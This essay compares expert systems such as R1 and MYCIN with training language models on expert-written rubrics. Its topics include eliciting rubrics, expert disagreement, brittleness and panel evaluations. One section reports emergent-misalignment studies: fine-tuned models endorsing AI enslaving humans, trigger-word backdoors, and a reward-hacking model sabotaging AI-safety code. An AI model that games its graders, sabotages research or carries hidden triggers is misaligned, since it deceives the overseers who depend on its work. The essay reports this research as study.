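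These figures probably overstate how much human experts could write down unaided, because algorithms found the criteria by searching large numbers of texts with the verdicts attached. A lawyer writing a rubric has less help than that. The study also didn't cover medicine, and a paper's citation count is a different kind of thing from a doctor's view that an answer is unsafe. Spangher and colleagues call the difference a gap, without claiming to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge (knowledge that people have but can't put into words). Still, specialists in professional fields do seem able to state most of what they agree on. The experience with R1 also suggests this, since its experts could state each missing rule once a mistake had reminded them of it.

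### What a model learns from an expert's criteria

The study by Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) is the most direct test of whether written criteria are worth having. The team trained one model of about seven billion parameters on some 20,000 medical questions, and another on about as many science questions. Compared with training on a judge model's 1-to-10 ratings made without criteria, training on criteria produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, and up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. The science result matters because that test was marked without a rubric.

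In a further experiment Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of HealthBench's own questions for training and kept 1,000 others for the test. That let them compare several ways of using what the experts had supplied:

| What the model learned from | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Imitating the experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge model's rating, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| A judge model's rating, made by comparison with an expert's answer | 31.7% |
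| Criteria that a language model drafted from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a language model drafted from an expert's answer | 35.9% |

The first, third and last rows all use the same kind of expert material, a good answer to the question. Copying it was the least effective use, and turning it into criteria was the most effective. So an expert who can write a good answer may not need to write the criteria as well, because the drafting model can list what the answer contains. Knowledge engineers did roughly the same with transcripts.

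The small differences in the table deserve less weight. Gunjal and colleagues describe human-written criteria and criteria based on expert answers as comparable, and the gap between 34.8 and 35.9 is too small to show that models write better criteria than physicians. But the human-written criteria didn't score higher even though they had the advantage of coming from the same benchmark as the test.

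Leaving out the expert's answer lowered the trained model's score by about four points when o3-mini, an OpenAI model, drafted the criteria. The drop was smaller with a better drafter: a model trained on criteria that GPT-4o wrote from the questions alone scored 34.2 per cent, within a point of one trained on human-written criteria. The expert's answer still helped, and the other models that drafted criteria without it, from a small Qwen model up to a 72-billion-parameter one, did worse than GPT-4o.

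The model apparently gained more from a long list of criteria than from experts' sense of which ones mattered most. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Removing the criteria for common faults made no difference, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which faults will occur.

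### Waiting for the mistakes

Experts usually write a rubric before training starts, when they can't know what the model will come up with. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the model is learning, by a method that resembles McDermott's:

1. The model in training answers a prompt several times, and so does an earlier version of it.
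2. A second model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights and merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge model scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and training proceeds as usual.

The team tried this on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 expert-written criteria per problem. On a separate set of problems, marked only by experts' criteria, the model scored 33.6 before training, 37.1 after training on criteria that o3-mini wrote in advance, and 39.2 after training on the experts' criteria. Adding criteria that o3-mini wrote by comparing answers raised the score to 41.5. When o3-mini saw one answer at a time instead, the score was 40.9, so most of the gain over the experts' criteria alone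 came from looking at actual answers, and only a little from comparing them. Comparison made more difference on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, where the model won 55.0 per cent of its contests, against 48.1 per cent when o3-mini saw single answers.

Like McDermott, Rezaei and colleagues use a system's own output to find what its specification lacks. But McDermott showed R1's output to a configuration expert, whereas in Rezaei and colleagues' method nobody with knowledge of the field looks at the answers. o3-mini is also instructed not to use its own knowledge to introduce criteria that aren't based on one of the answers. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but it also rules out the kind of recall that made R1's reviews so productive, when one mistake reminded the expert of three other things.

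One of the paper's examples, a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, shows the risk. The expert's criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. That is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a chemist would want to penalise the claim. Rezaei and colleagues instead give it as an example of a good quality that the rubric would overlook.

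The new criteria also tend to draw less on expert knowledge. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the expert takes off 5 points for claiming that glyoxal undergoes a particular reaction, and 10 for proposing a molecule with an impossible shape. The criteria that o3-mini added ask for a clear step-by-step procedure, safety advice at each stage, concise writing and no switching between languages. These are reasonable requests, but somebody who knew little chemistry could have made most of them, whereas R1's experts were adding facts about computers.

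The additions don't last either, because o3-mini starts a new list each time the model being trained practises on a prompt. In R1, a new rule stayed in the system and applied to every later order. The trained model may keep the benefit of the additions, but the process doesn't build up a record of expertise that people can read.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) stays closer to the older practice. Experts write comments in the margins of a text, and a language model infers their criteria from the comments. After several rounds of revision, the list of criteria covered more of a reference rubric in five of the six fields tested, but it also included a few more unnecessary items. As at Digital, the experts only have to object to something in front of them, not state a general criterion.

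### Would another expert write the same list?

An expert system often contained the knowledge of one or two people, and a rubric may have a single author. If a second expert would have written a quite different rubric, a model trained on the first one is learning one person's preferences.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 grading criteria. Experts who hadn't written the task then reviewed its rubric, and they judged 93.9 per cent of the criteria justified.

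That figure is high, but it answers a limited question. The reviewers judged only whether each finished criterion, which another expert had already helped edit, was accurate and relevant. An expert could agree that everything on a list belongs there and still have left out half of it when writing the list alone. R1's experts would presumably have approved nearly every rule in the 250-rule prototype, since it handled simple orders correctly, but their approval would have revealed nothing about the 500 rules added later.

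Experts also differ when they apply the same list. Akyürek and colleagues asked pairs of experts to decide which criteria two models' answers met on 101 tasks. The experts' agreement was 0.589, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the instructions had required every criterion to be objective enough for most readers to agree on it. The best judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at about 0.60. These models could therefore reasonably stand in for a second expert, but this level of agreement doesn't show that either the models or the experts are right.

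Newer results from teaching are worse. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' research proposals against 36 criteria and the students' peer feedback against 24. Their agreement on a similar scale was 0.198. That number understates their agreement, because nearly all the students got the same grade on several criteria, and this kind of statistic gives little credit for agreeing on the usual grade. The raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.787. On the proposals, though, the instructors disagreed most about motivation, approach and methodology, where one would most want an expert's opinion.

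Neither study had two experts independently write rubrics for the same task. A company that already employs hundreds of experts could run this experiment cheaply, and it would measure what experts leave out of their rubrics, which the 93.9 per cent figure can't.

### Whose knowledge is in a drafted criterion?

Language models have made criteria very easy to produce. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Medical questions make up 27 per cent of these and average more than 30 criteria each, or roughly 900,000 criteria for medicine alone. The professionals who worked on PRBench wrote about 19,000. Automation would have removed the bottleneck if the only difficulty were writing down enough statements.

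When a model drafts criteria from an expert's answer, the criteria at least start from an identifiable person's judgment. If the model has only the question, it draws on what it learned in training. That includes a great deal of expert writing, but nobody can ask whoever a criterion came from what they meant by it or when it stops applying.

A reference answer doesn't guarantee that a rubric reflects expert knowledge either. One science question in the training set that Gunjal and colleagues released asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. Immulcifiers don't exist, and the question's writer probably meant emulsifiers. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. From this, o3-mini drafted a rubric that gives 5 points for choosing ethanol and 4 for explaining how immulcifiers work.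 A chemist would most likely have questioned the word. RubricHub takes some of its science questions from the same collection.

One bad rubric is weak evidence of how often this happens. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested model-drafted criteria more systematically, on 105 HealthBench questions. They had three recent models write a rubric from each question alone. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then answered the questions and edited its answers to meet every drafted criterion. If the drafted criteria cover what physicians care about, the edited answers should also meet more of the physicians' own criteria.

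Editing answers to meet rubrics drafted by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, did not improve how they did on the physicians' criteria. Editing them to meet rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 helped slightly. Answers edited to fail the drafted criteria also failed many more of the physicians' criteria. So the drafted rubrics were useful for noticing when an answer had got worse, but of little use for improving a good one.

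This doesn't prove that the physicians were right and the models wrong, because editing answers to satisfy the physicians' criteria didn't reliably raise scores on the models' criteria either. The two lists overlap on what any decent answer must contain and differ on the rest.

Drafted criteria probably worked so well for Gunjal and colleagues because their model was small and still had most of the basics to learn, while GPT-5.6-Terra's first attempt already covered them. The items that remain on the physicians' lists are the ones another model didn't think of. R1 was in a similar position in the spring of 1979, when it could configure simple orders but didn't yet have most of its rules. McDermott got the rest by showing experts the system's actual output and asking what was wrong with it. A company with a limited budget for physicians would probably get more from doing the same than from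 having them write rubrics from scratch.

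## What happens on cases the experts did not foresee?

R1's missing rules were discovered because a configuration expert saw that a diagram was wrong. In ordinary use, the person looking at the output may not know enough to object. It then matters whether the system fails gradually or suddenly on unfamiliar cases, and whether it gives any warning. Expert systems failed suddenly and without warning on cases their builders had not foreseen, a problem researchers called brittleness.

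### Cholera and tetracycline

An interpreter like R1's applies whichever rules match the case. On a strange case, the program may stop because no rules match, and the user at least learns that the rules don't cover it. But some rules may match anyway. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, imagined a program for skin diseases that receives the details of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and diagnoses measles. Nothing in the interpreter's cycle checks whether the people who wrote the rules had cars in mind, so the program could check this only if somebody had thought to write a rule for it.

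John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect their own limitations. His example was MYCIN. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and McCarthy thought the patient would most likely die long before the drug had worked.

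MYCIN applied its rules correctly in the cholera case. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for illness or death, so its rules could not represent the possibility that a patient might die before the drug worked. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) adds that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A medical student who had never seen cholera could work out from the severe diarrhoea that the patient needed fluids, but MYCIN could not, because it had no such model.

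MYCIN did catch one kind of unfamiliar input. If a user typed the name of a bacterium it had no entry for, it printed "unrecognized response". It would have done this for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. But it accepted familiar names even in situations nobody had planned for, as in the cholera case.

MYCIN could also print a notice about its limits. When a user asked how it treated pneumococcal pneumonia, it listed the three infections it covered: bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), meningitis and cystitis. According to the notice, MYCIN's knowledge was incomplete, so it would treat all other infections like bacteremia. It then gave penicillin and ampicillin as first choices, for 28 days. The user was fairly warned, but a programmer had written the warning in advance, and the program did not check whether pneumonia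 was enough like bacteremia for the advice to be safe.

The safeguard was the doctor, whom McCarthy expected to know that the diarrhoea needed treating and to look elsewhere for how to do it. Some of the specialists he consulted would have let doctors use MYCIN if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it fit only for experiments, because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

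### Typing in common sense

Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system at the limits of its knowledge to someone walking off the edge of a high plateau. People reach the limits of their expertise too, but they fall more gently because they have layers of more general knowledge to land on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on the idea that current behaves something like water in pipes, then on turning the thing off and on or hitting it. A person can also see that a milling machine with a hole accidentally drilled through its base will still do for large parts but not for small ones that might drop through, whereas a factory scheduling program that treated the machine as a single item could not make that distinction.

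Their remedy was Cyc, a project to give a computer the knowledge that everybody has. They argued that a program that knows very little also learns very slowly, so people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. After that, the program could learn faster by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries. They estimated that Cyc needed just under a million entries, which would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. One basis for the number of entries was a guess by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that people store four new things an hour while growing up, which comes to 800,000 over roughly 200,000 hours.

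Cyc eventually took 2,000 person-years of work, ten times the 1987 estimate. A 1995 progress report, *CYC*, counts 100 person-years of effort, about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handwritten statements of common sense. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced that Cyc was ready for practical use after 31 years. In an obituary for the project, also titled *Cyc*, the writer Yuxi Liu puts the cost at $200 million, four times the estimate, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence.

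One comparison bears on whether Cyc's broad general knowledge helped. In the early 2000s, Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, then tested their programs on 100 new exam questions. All three did about as well as an average student, but Cyc came third. The second-place team had started with no stock of general knowledge. Even on the questions that called for a little common sense, another program clearly beat Cyc. The organisers were surprised, and suggested that Cyc's engineers hadn't had enough time to put its existing knowledge to use. A chemistry exam may also be a poor test of the benefits of everyday knowledge.

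Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whom Marcus (2023) quotes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, called Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense, and used its way of representing knowledge in his own research for decades. His praise is for what Cyc could represent. It doesn't show that Cyc made working expert systems fail more gently, and the chemistry test is not encouraging on that point.

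### From Leeds to eight hospital centres

It didn't take a spotted car to expose a system's limits. Sometimes moving it to another hospital was enough.

At the University of Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal led a team that developed a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem instead of rules, combining how common each disease was with how often each symptom occurred in patients who had it. As with a rule base, its knowledge might not cover every case. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reports a test on 304 patients. The program was right 91.8 per cent of the time, against 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

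*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later trial of the program with over 250 doctors in eight centres across England, two of them in Leeds. Doctors used the program in 5,739 cases with a known final diagnosis, and its first choice was right in 3,911 of them (68.2 per cent).

Part of that fall of more than 23 points comes from which cases the team counted. Doctors often skipped the program when the diagnosis was obvious, and including those cases brought its accuracy to just over 70 per cent. The doctors' inexperience may explain another part. The program could use only what a doctor had noticed and entered, and Adams and colleagues attribute the less impressive results to the new trial's doctors being more junior than those in the original study.

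The mix of patients matters too. Before the program arrived, 304 of the 600 patients at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, meaning pain with no particular disease behind it. At Whipps Cross Hospital in London, 1,085 of 1,611 did. The odds that a patient had a specific disease were therefore about 1 to 1 in Leeds and 1 to 2 at Whipps Cross. Suppose a symptom is four times as common in patients with a specific disease as in those with non-specific pain. By Bayes' theorem, the symptom multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1 in Leeds (80 per cent) and 2 to 1 at Whipps Cross (67 per cent). A program that used the Leeds odds at Whipps Cross would report 80 per cent there too, and nothing on the screen would show that the figure was wrong.

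The system lost much of its accuracy in the move, but it still improved diagnosis at the hospitals. The accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent, although the paper form that came with the program accounted for some of the gain. Among doctors who used only the form, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent.

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, looked for the same pattern across 32 studies of these tools. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a tool flags a sick patient divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. Tests at the site where a tool was developed gave a ratio 8.2 times as high as tests at an independent site. A tool that is right on 90 per cent of sick patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones has a ratio of 81. Dividing by 8.2 leaves about 10, roughly the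 ratio of a tool that is right on 76 per cent of each. The ratio was also three times as high when developers tested their own tool. These comparisons are between studies, mostly of different tools, so some of the gap may have other causes.

### What broad pretraining changed

A language model has no trouble with McCarthy's cholera patient. It has learned from medical writing that cholera patients need fluids, and it can connect that with a question about antibiotics. Training on huge amounts of text supplied the general knowledge that Lenat's team tried to enter by hand. It also supplied much of the ability to fail gradually, rather than abruptly, on unfamiliar cases, which expert systems lacked. It is less clear what training against experts' criteria adds, and how far that addition applies to cases the experts did not foresee.

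The training method seems to affect how well a model handles cases the experts did not foresee. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested over 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not show similar gains on other kinds of task. The team then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement generalised well to other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked answers often lost general ability. This result favours models trained on expert-written criteria, since they also learn by reinforcement. But a program can check answers in mathematics, and gains from training on a judge model's opinions might not generalise as well.

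*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, by Lavender Jiang and colleagues (2025), offers some encouraging evidence from NYU Langone Health in New York. It tested models on five predictions from patients' records, such as whether a patient would be readmitted or an insurer would refuse to pay. Without further training, large general models did poorly on four of the five. A model with only a billion parameters, trained partly on the hospital's own notes and then tuned for the tasks, beat much larger ones and also worked on records from another health system. This shows that a model can still work after a move between hospitals, but it is weak evidence about rubrics, because the model learned from what had happened to patients and not from criteria that doctors wrote.

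Members of the public who use language models are a modern counterpart to the junior doctors of 1986. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Given the full description, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those consulting the models often didn't tell them enough. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but a test in which an expert writes out the case would not show whether they are.

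### Guessing costs nothing

McCarthy's other complaint, that programs don't recognise their own limits, remains more valid. A language model can express uncertainty, while MYCIN had no rule for doing so in a case like cholera. Whether the model does so depends partly on what its training rewards.

The warfarin rubric, which gives 3 of its 15 points for naming paracetamol, shows how this can go wrong. If a model guesses which painkiller is safe, its score rises by 0.20 when it is right and doesn't fall when it is wrong, because no criterion covers that mistake. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of prompts, training will favour guessing, even though the expert never meant to encourage it and each criterion looks sensible when read alone.

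Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao measured an effect like this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They gave models mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Ordinary reinforcement training on solvable problems cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80 per cent in some cases. When a tenth of the training problems were unsolvable and models were rewarded for declining to answer those, they largely went back to doing so, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. They also declined factual questions more often, although the training had not included any.

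*AbstentionBench*, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), provides similar evidence. It tested 20 models on questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. Training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer such questions, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science.

Both studies predate the current models, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the incentive is built into the scoring. An expert can fix this fairly easily by writing a rubric that penalises confident wrong answers or gives points for asking a question, and by including training prompts for which asking is the only good response. With MYCIN, someone would have had to write rules for every way a case could fall outside its field, whereas a model seems able to learn the general habit from a modest number of examples.

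### Narrow training, wide effects

Rule bases did limit the harm a wrong rule could do. An error in the rule about multiplexers could affect only orders that met the rule's conditions, not orders without multiplexers. Training a language model changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so training in one field can alter its behaviour in fields that nobody was thinking about.

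In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what to try when bored. On eight questions selected for the experiment, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and some recommended dangerous activities to the user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

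Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. One plausible reading is that secretly putting a flaw in someone's program implies something about the character of whoever is answering, and the model learned that character along with the code. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the most affected model gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

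That experiment used imitation rather than a grader. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, came closer to how expert-tuned models are trained. The team trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using graders that gave high scores to bad answers in a single field, such as inaccurate health information or insecure code. The model also became misaligned on unrelated questions, and more so if it started from a version without the usual safety training. In some of its written reasoning, it described itself as playing a "bad boy" persona. The team also found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger with the misalignment, which they labelled a toxic persona. Suppressing this pattern reduced the bad behaviour.

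The damage was surprisingly easy to undo. Thirty training steps on 120 good examples brought measured misalignment back to zero in a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Good examples from an unrelated field could work too. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions. Misalignment appeared only once the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters depending on the field.

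Later work confirmed the effect but found very different rates:

- Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.
- Craig Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open-weight models, in *The Devil in the Details* (2025). Only 0.68 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07 per cent before the training.
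- Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on the tests that scored its code, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). When they later asked it to work on code for research into AI safety, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

A company that trains on its experts' criteria would not hire physicians to write rubrics that reward false medical advice. Occasional faulty items, like the rubric about "immulcifiers", are probably far too rare to matter, if the proportions that Wang and colleagues found apply here. The Anthropic result is more troubling, because a model can learn to cheat from an imperfect grader without anybody intending it.

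The training data needn't be harmful, either. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use old-fashioned names for bird species. The model began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century on other subjects too, and gave the electrical telegraph as an example of a major recent invention. An expert checking the training answers would have found outdated bird names but nothing dangerous. A firm's preferred style or an old edition of a professional guideline might have a similar but milder effect.

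### Testing away from the field

A tester could guess where MYCIN would fail because the program covered three infections and a fixed list of organisms. The tester could try patients with organisms just outside that list, or patients with organisms on it who needed something other than an antibiotic. After a change to one rule, it made sense to rerun the cases that could meet that rule's conditions.

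An expert-tuned model still needs those tests and a trial at each new site with the people who will use it. But a medical model that passes all of them may now answer questions about money differently, or answer "I don't know" more or less readily. Testers therefore need to ask the model the same broad set of questions before and after training, most of them unrelated to the training, and compare the answers. They need to do this even when the new training data looks harmless and scores in the intended field have risen.

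The number of answers a tester must read to find a misaligned one depends on how rare they are. If 20 per cent of answers are misaligned, a tester who reads 14 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At Dickson's rate of 0.68 per cent, the tester would have to read about 440 for the same chance. A firm that tunes a model on the 100 to 200 examples AWS recommends could easily need more answers for this check than it used examples for training.

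Even a large test can miss the problem if all the questions look alike. Betley and colleagues trained one set of models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger word appeared in the prompt. About half of these models' answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt contained the word, compared with well under 1 per cent when it did not. A real training set may contain accidental triggers, such as a standard heading on every prompt. Dickson found that asking for answers in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, roughly doubled the rate of misalignment. So some of the unrelated questions should use the same format as the training prompts, including the firm's usual headings and instructions.

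## What does approval by a panel of experts establish?

Whoever runs these tests must also decide which answers are acceptable, and in medicine they usually ask a panel of experts. Stanford did this with MYCIN in the 1970s, and AI companies now do it with language models.

A panel that reads case notes can establish only that a program agrees with experts. Suppose a program diagnoses appendicitis, and three surgeons who read the notes say they would have made the same diagnosis. The surgeons may all be making the same mistake. If an operation then reveals an inflamed appendix, the diagnosis was correct. The program benefited the patient if they did better than they would have without it, but even a correct diagnosis brings no benefit if the doctor had already reached it.

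### MYCIN's three evaluations

The Stanford team ran three studies of MYCIN's advice. In the first, five specialists from Stanford's own infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases, and their approval rating was just under 75 per cent. The team improved the rules and tried again with ten reviewers, half of them from other centres. Approval was again about 75 per cent.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains why these figures were hard to interpret. The team had wanted 90 per cent before doctors used the program, so 75 per cent seemed low. But nobody had asked the reviewers to rate human specialists in the same way. If specialists often disagree, 75 per cent might have been the best anyone could get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. One objected that the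 program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, first wrote down what they would prescribe, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

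| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists together | 55.5% | 22 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
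| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The ratings measure agreement, while the last column measures whether the drugs would have worked against the organism the hospital eventually identified, which is a limited test of correctness. The study didn't measure whether patients benefited, because none of them received MYCIN's prescription.

MYCIN got 52 favourable ratings out of 80, the most of the ten prescribers and two more than the highest-rated faculty member. A statistical test showed that the ten were not all equally good, but they included a medical student, so the result doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that the evaluators found its prescriptions about as acceptable as a specialist's. That was a considerable achievement for a 1970s program, and the unblinded studies could not have shown it.

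The zero in the last column is only weak evidence of a low miss rate, because it comes from ten cases. If MYCIN misses a treatable infection in a proportion $p$ of cases like these, the chance of no misses in ten cases is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is still 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.26. So by the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26 per cent. Yu and colleagues would have needed about 300 cases without a miss to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. They mention tests on several hundred other cases that confirmed the program's competence, but they don't give a miss rate for them.

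More cases would have meant more work for the evaluators, and some reviewers in the second study had already taken over a year to return their forms.

### When the experts disagree

MYCIN prescribed penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight evaluators had also prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated MYCIN's prescription not acceptable, so it did not get majority approval.

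This kind of split was common. In a later analysis of the same data, Reed Letsinger found that pairs of evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. Evaluators accepted slightly over half of all prescriptions, so they would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time by chance. Disagreement on this scale pushes everybody's score towards the middle, which makes it hard to tell a good prescriber from a mediocre one.

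Letsinger looked for a cause of the disagreement that the team could correct for. If some evaluators had been stricter than others, the team could have adjusted their scores, but strictness explained almost none of the disagreement. A few odd cases or prescribers didn't explain it either. Some of it was carelessness. In 37 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to their own or rated the same treatment differently for two prescribers.

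Letsinger also scored the evaluators against each other, using their own prescriptions. They averaged 70 per cent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have read the ten prescriptions before choosing their own. Even so, MYCIN's first place depended partly on whom the study compared it with.

De Dombal's team could compare its program with each patient's final diagnosis. MYCIN's builders considered a similar test but chose expert opinion as their standard instead. A doctor may sensibly treat the four most likely bacteria and then find that the patient has a rare fifth one, which no expert would have suspected. Some patients also die despite the best treatment, and others recover despite the wrong one. MYCIN's builders therefore counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where both turned out to be wrong.

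Approval by a panel of experts is a reasonable way to judge one decision made with limited information. Over many patients, though, luck averages out, so researchers can check whether patients did better when their doctors followed the advice, which nobody ever did for MYCIN.

### R1 in the factory

A computer configuration should be easier to judge than a meningitis treatment, because someone eventually has to build the machine. Before that happened, a panel also had to approve R1's configurations. In October and November 1979, six experts checked its diagrams for the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the rest.

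The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten involved finer detail than human configurers normally worked out. The experts reported mistakes after each batch of ten orders, and McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected them before the next batch. The experts were extremely impressed, and Digital put R1 into regular use. People there expected that it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly.

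From May to December 1980, the staff who supervised R1 in the factories sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- R1's database described a component wrongly.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- Somebody had entered the order incorrectly.
- The person reporting the problem had misunderstood, and nothing was wrong.

The first three are faults in R1. Three fifths of 40 per cent is 24 per cent, so R1 itself probably got about one order in four wrong. This figure is rough because McDermott gives no breakdown beyond "fairly evenly", and the supervisors may have missed some faults.

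The panel's test had predicted this quite well. Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is also 24 per cent, if no order contained more than one. Digital seems to have discounted the mistakes because they were easy to fix, but fixing known faults doesn't show how many others remain. The number of new faults to expect in the next case is roughly the number of faults that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of cases examined. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Here it gives 12 divided by 50, or about one new fault every four orders.

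The close match is partly luck. With 50 orders, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 14 to 37 per cent, and by late 1980 R1 was handling larger orders and a second model of computer. But nothing in the test justified expecting 90 per cent. To be reasonably confident of that, Digital would have needed about 29 new orders in a row without a mistake.

McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer". He valued the problem reports as a way to keep testing the program after the panel had finished.

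The factories also found a problem that checking diagrams would not have revealed. About a fifth of orders were missing some part, and the factory would assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. R1 added the missing parts, as its designers had intended, so its diagram showed a machine that the factory could not yet build. A manager's complaint about this in July 1980 shocked McDermott. The diagrams were correct but did not help the factory assemble those orders. The six experts had been asked about correctness, and an expert on configuration didn't necessarily know what the factory did with an incomplete order.

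### Which experts, and when

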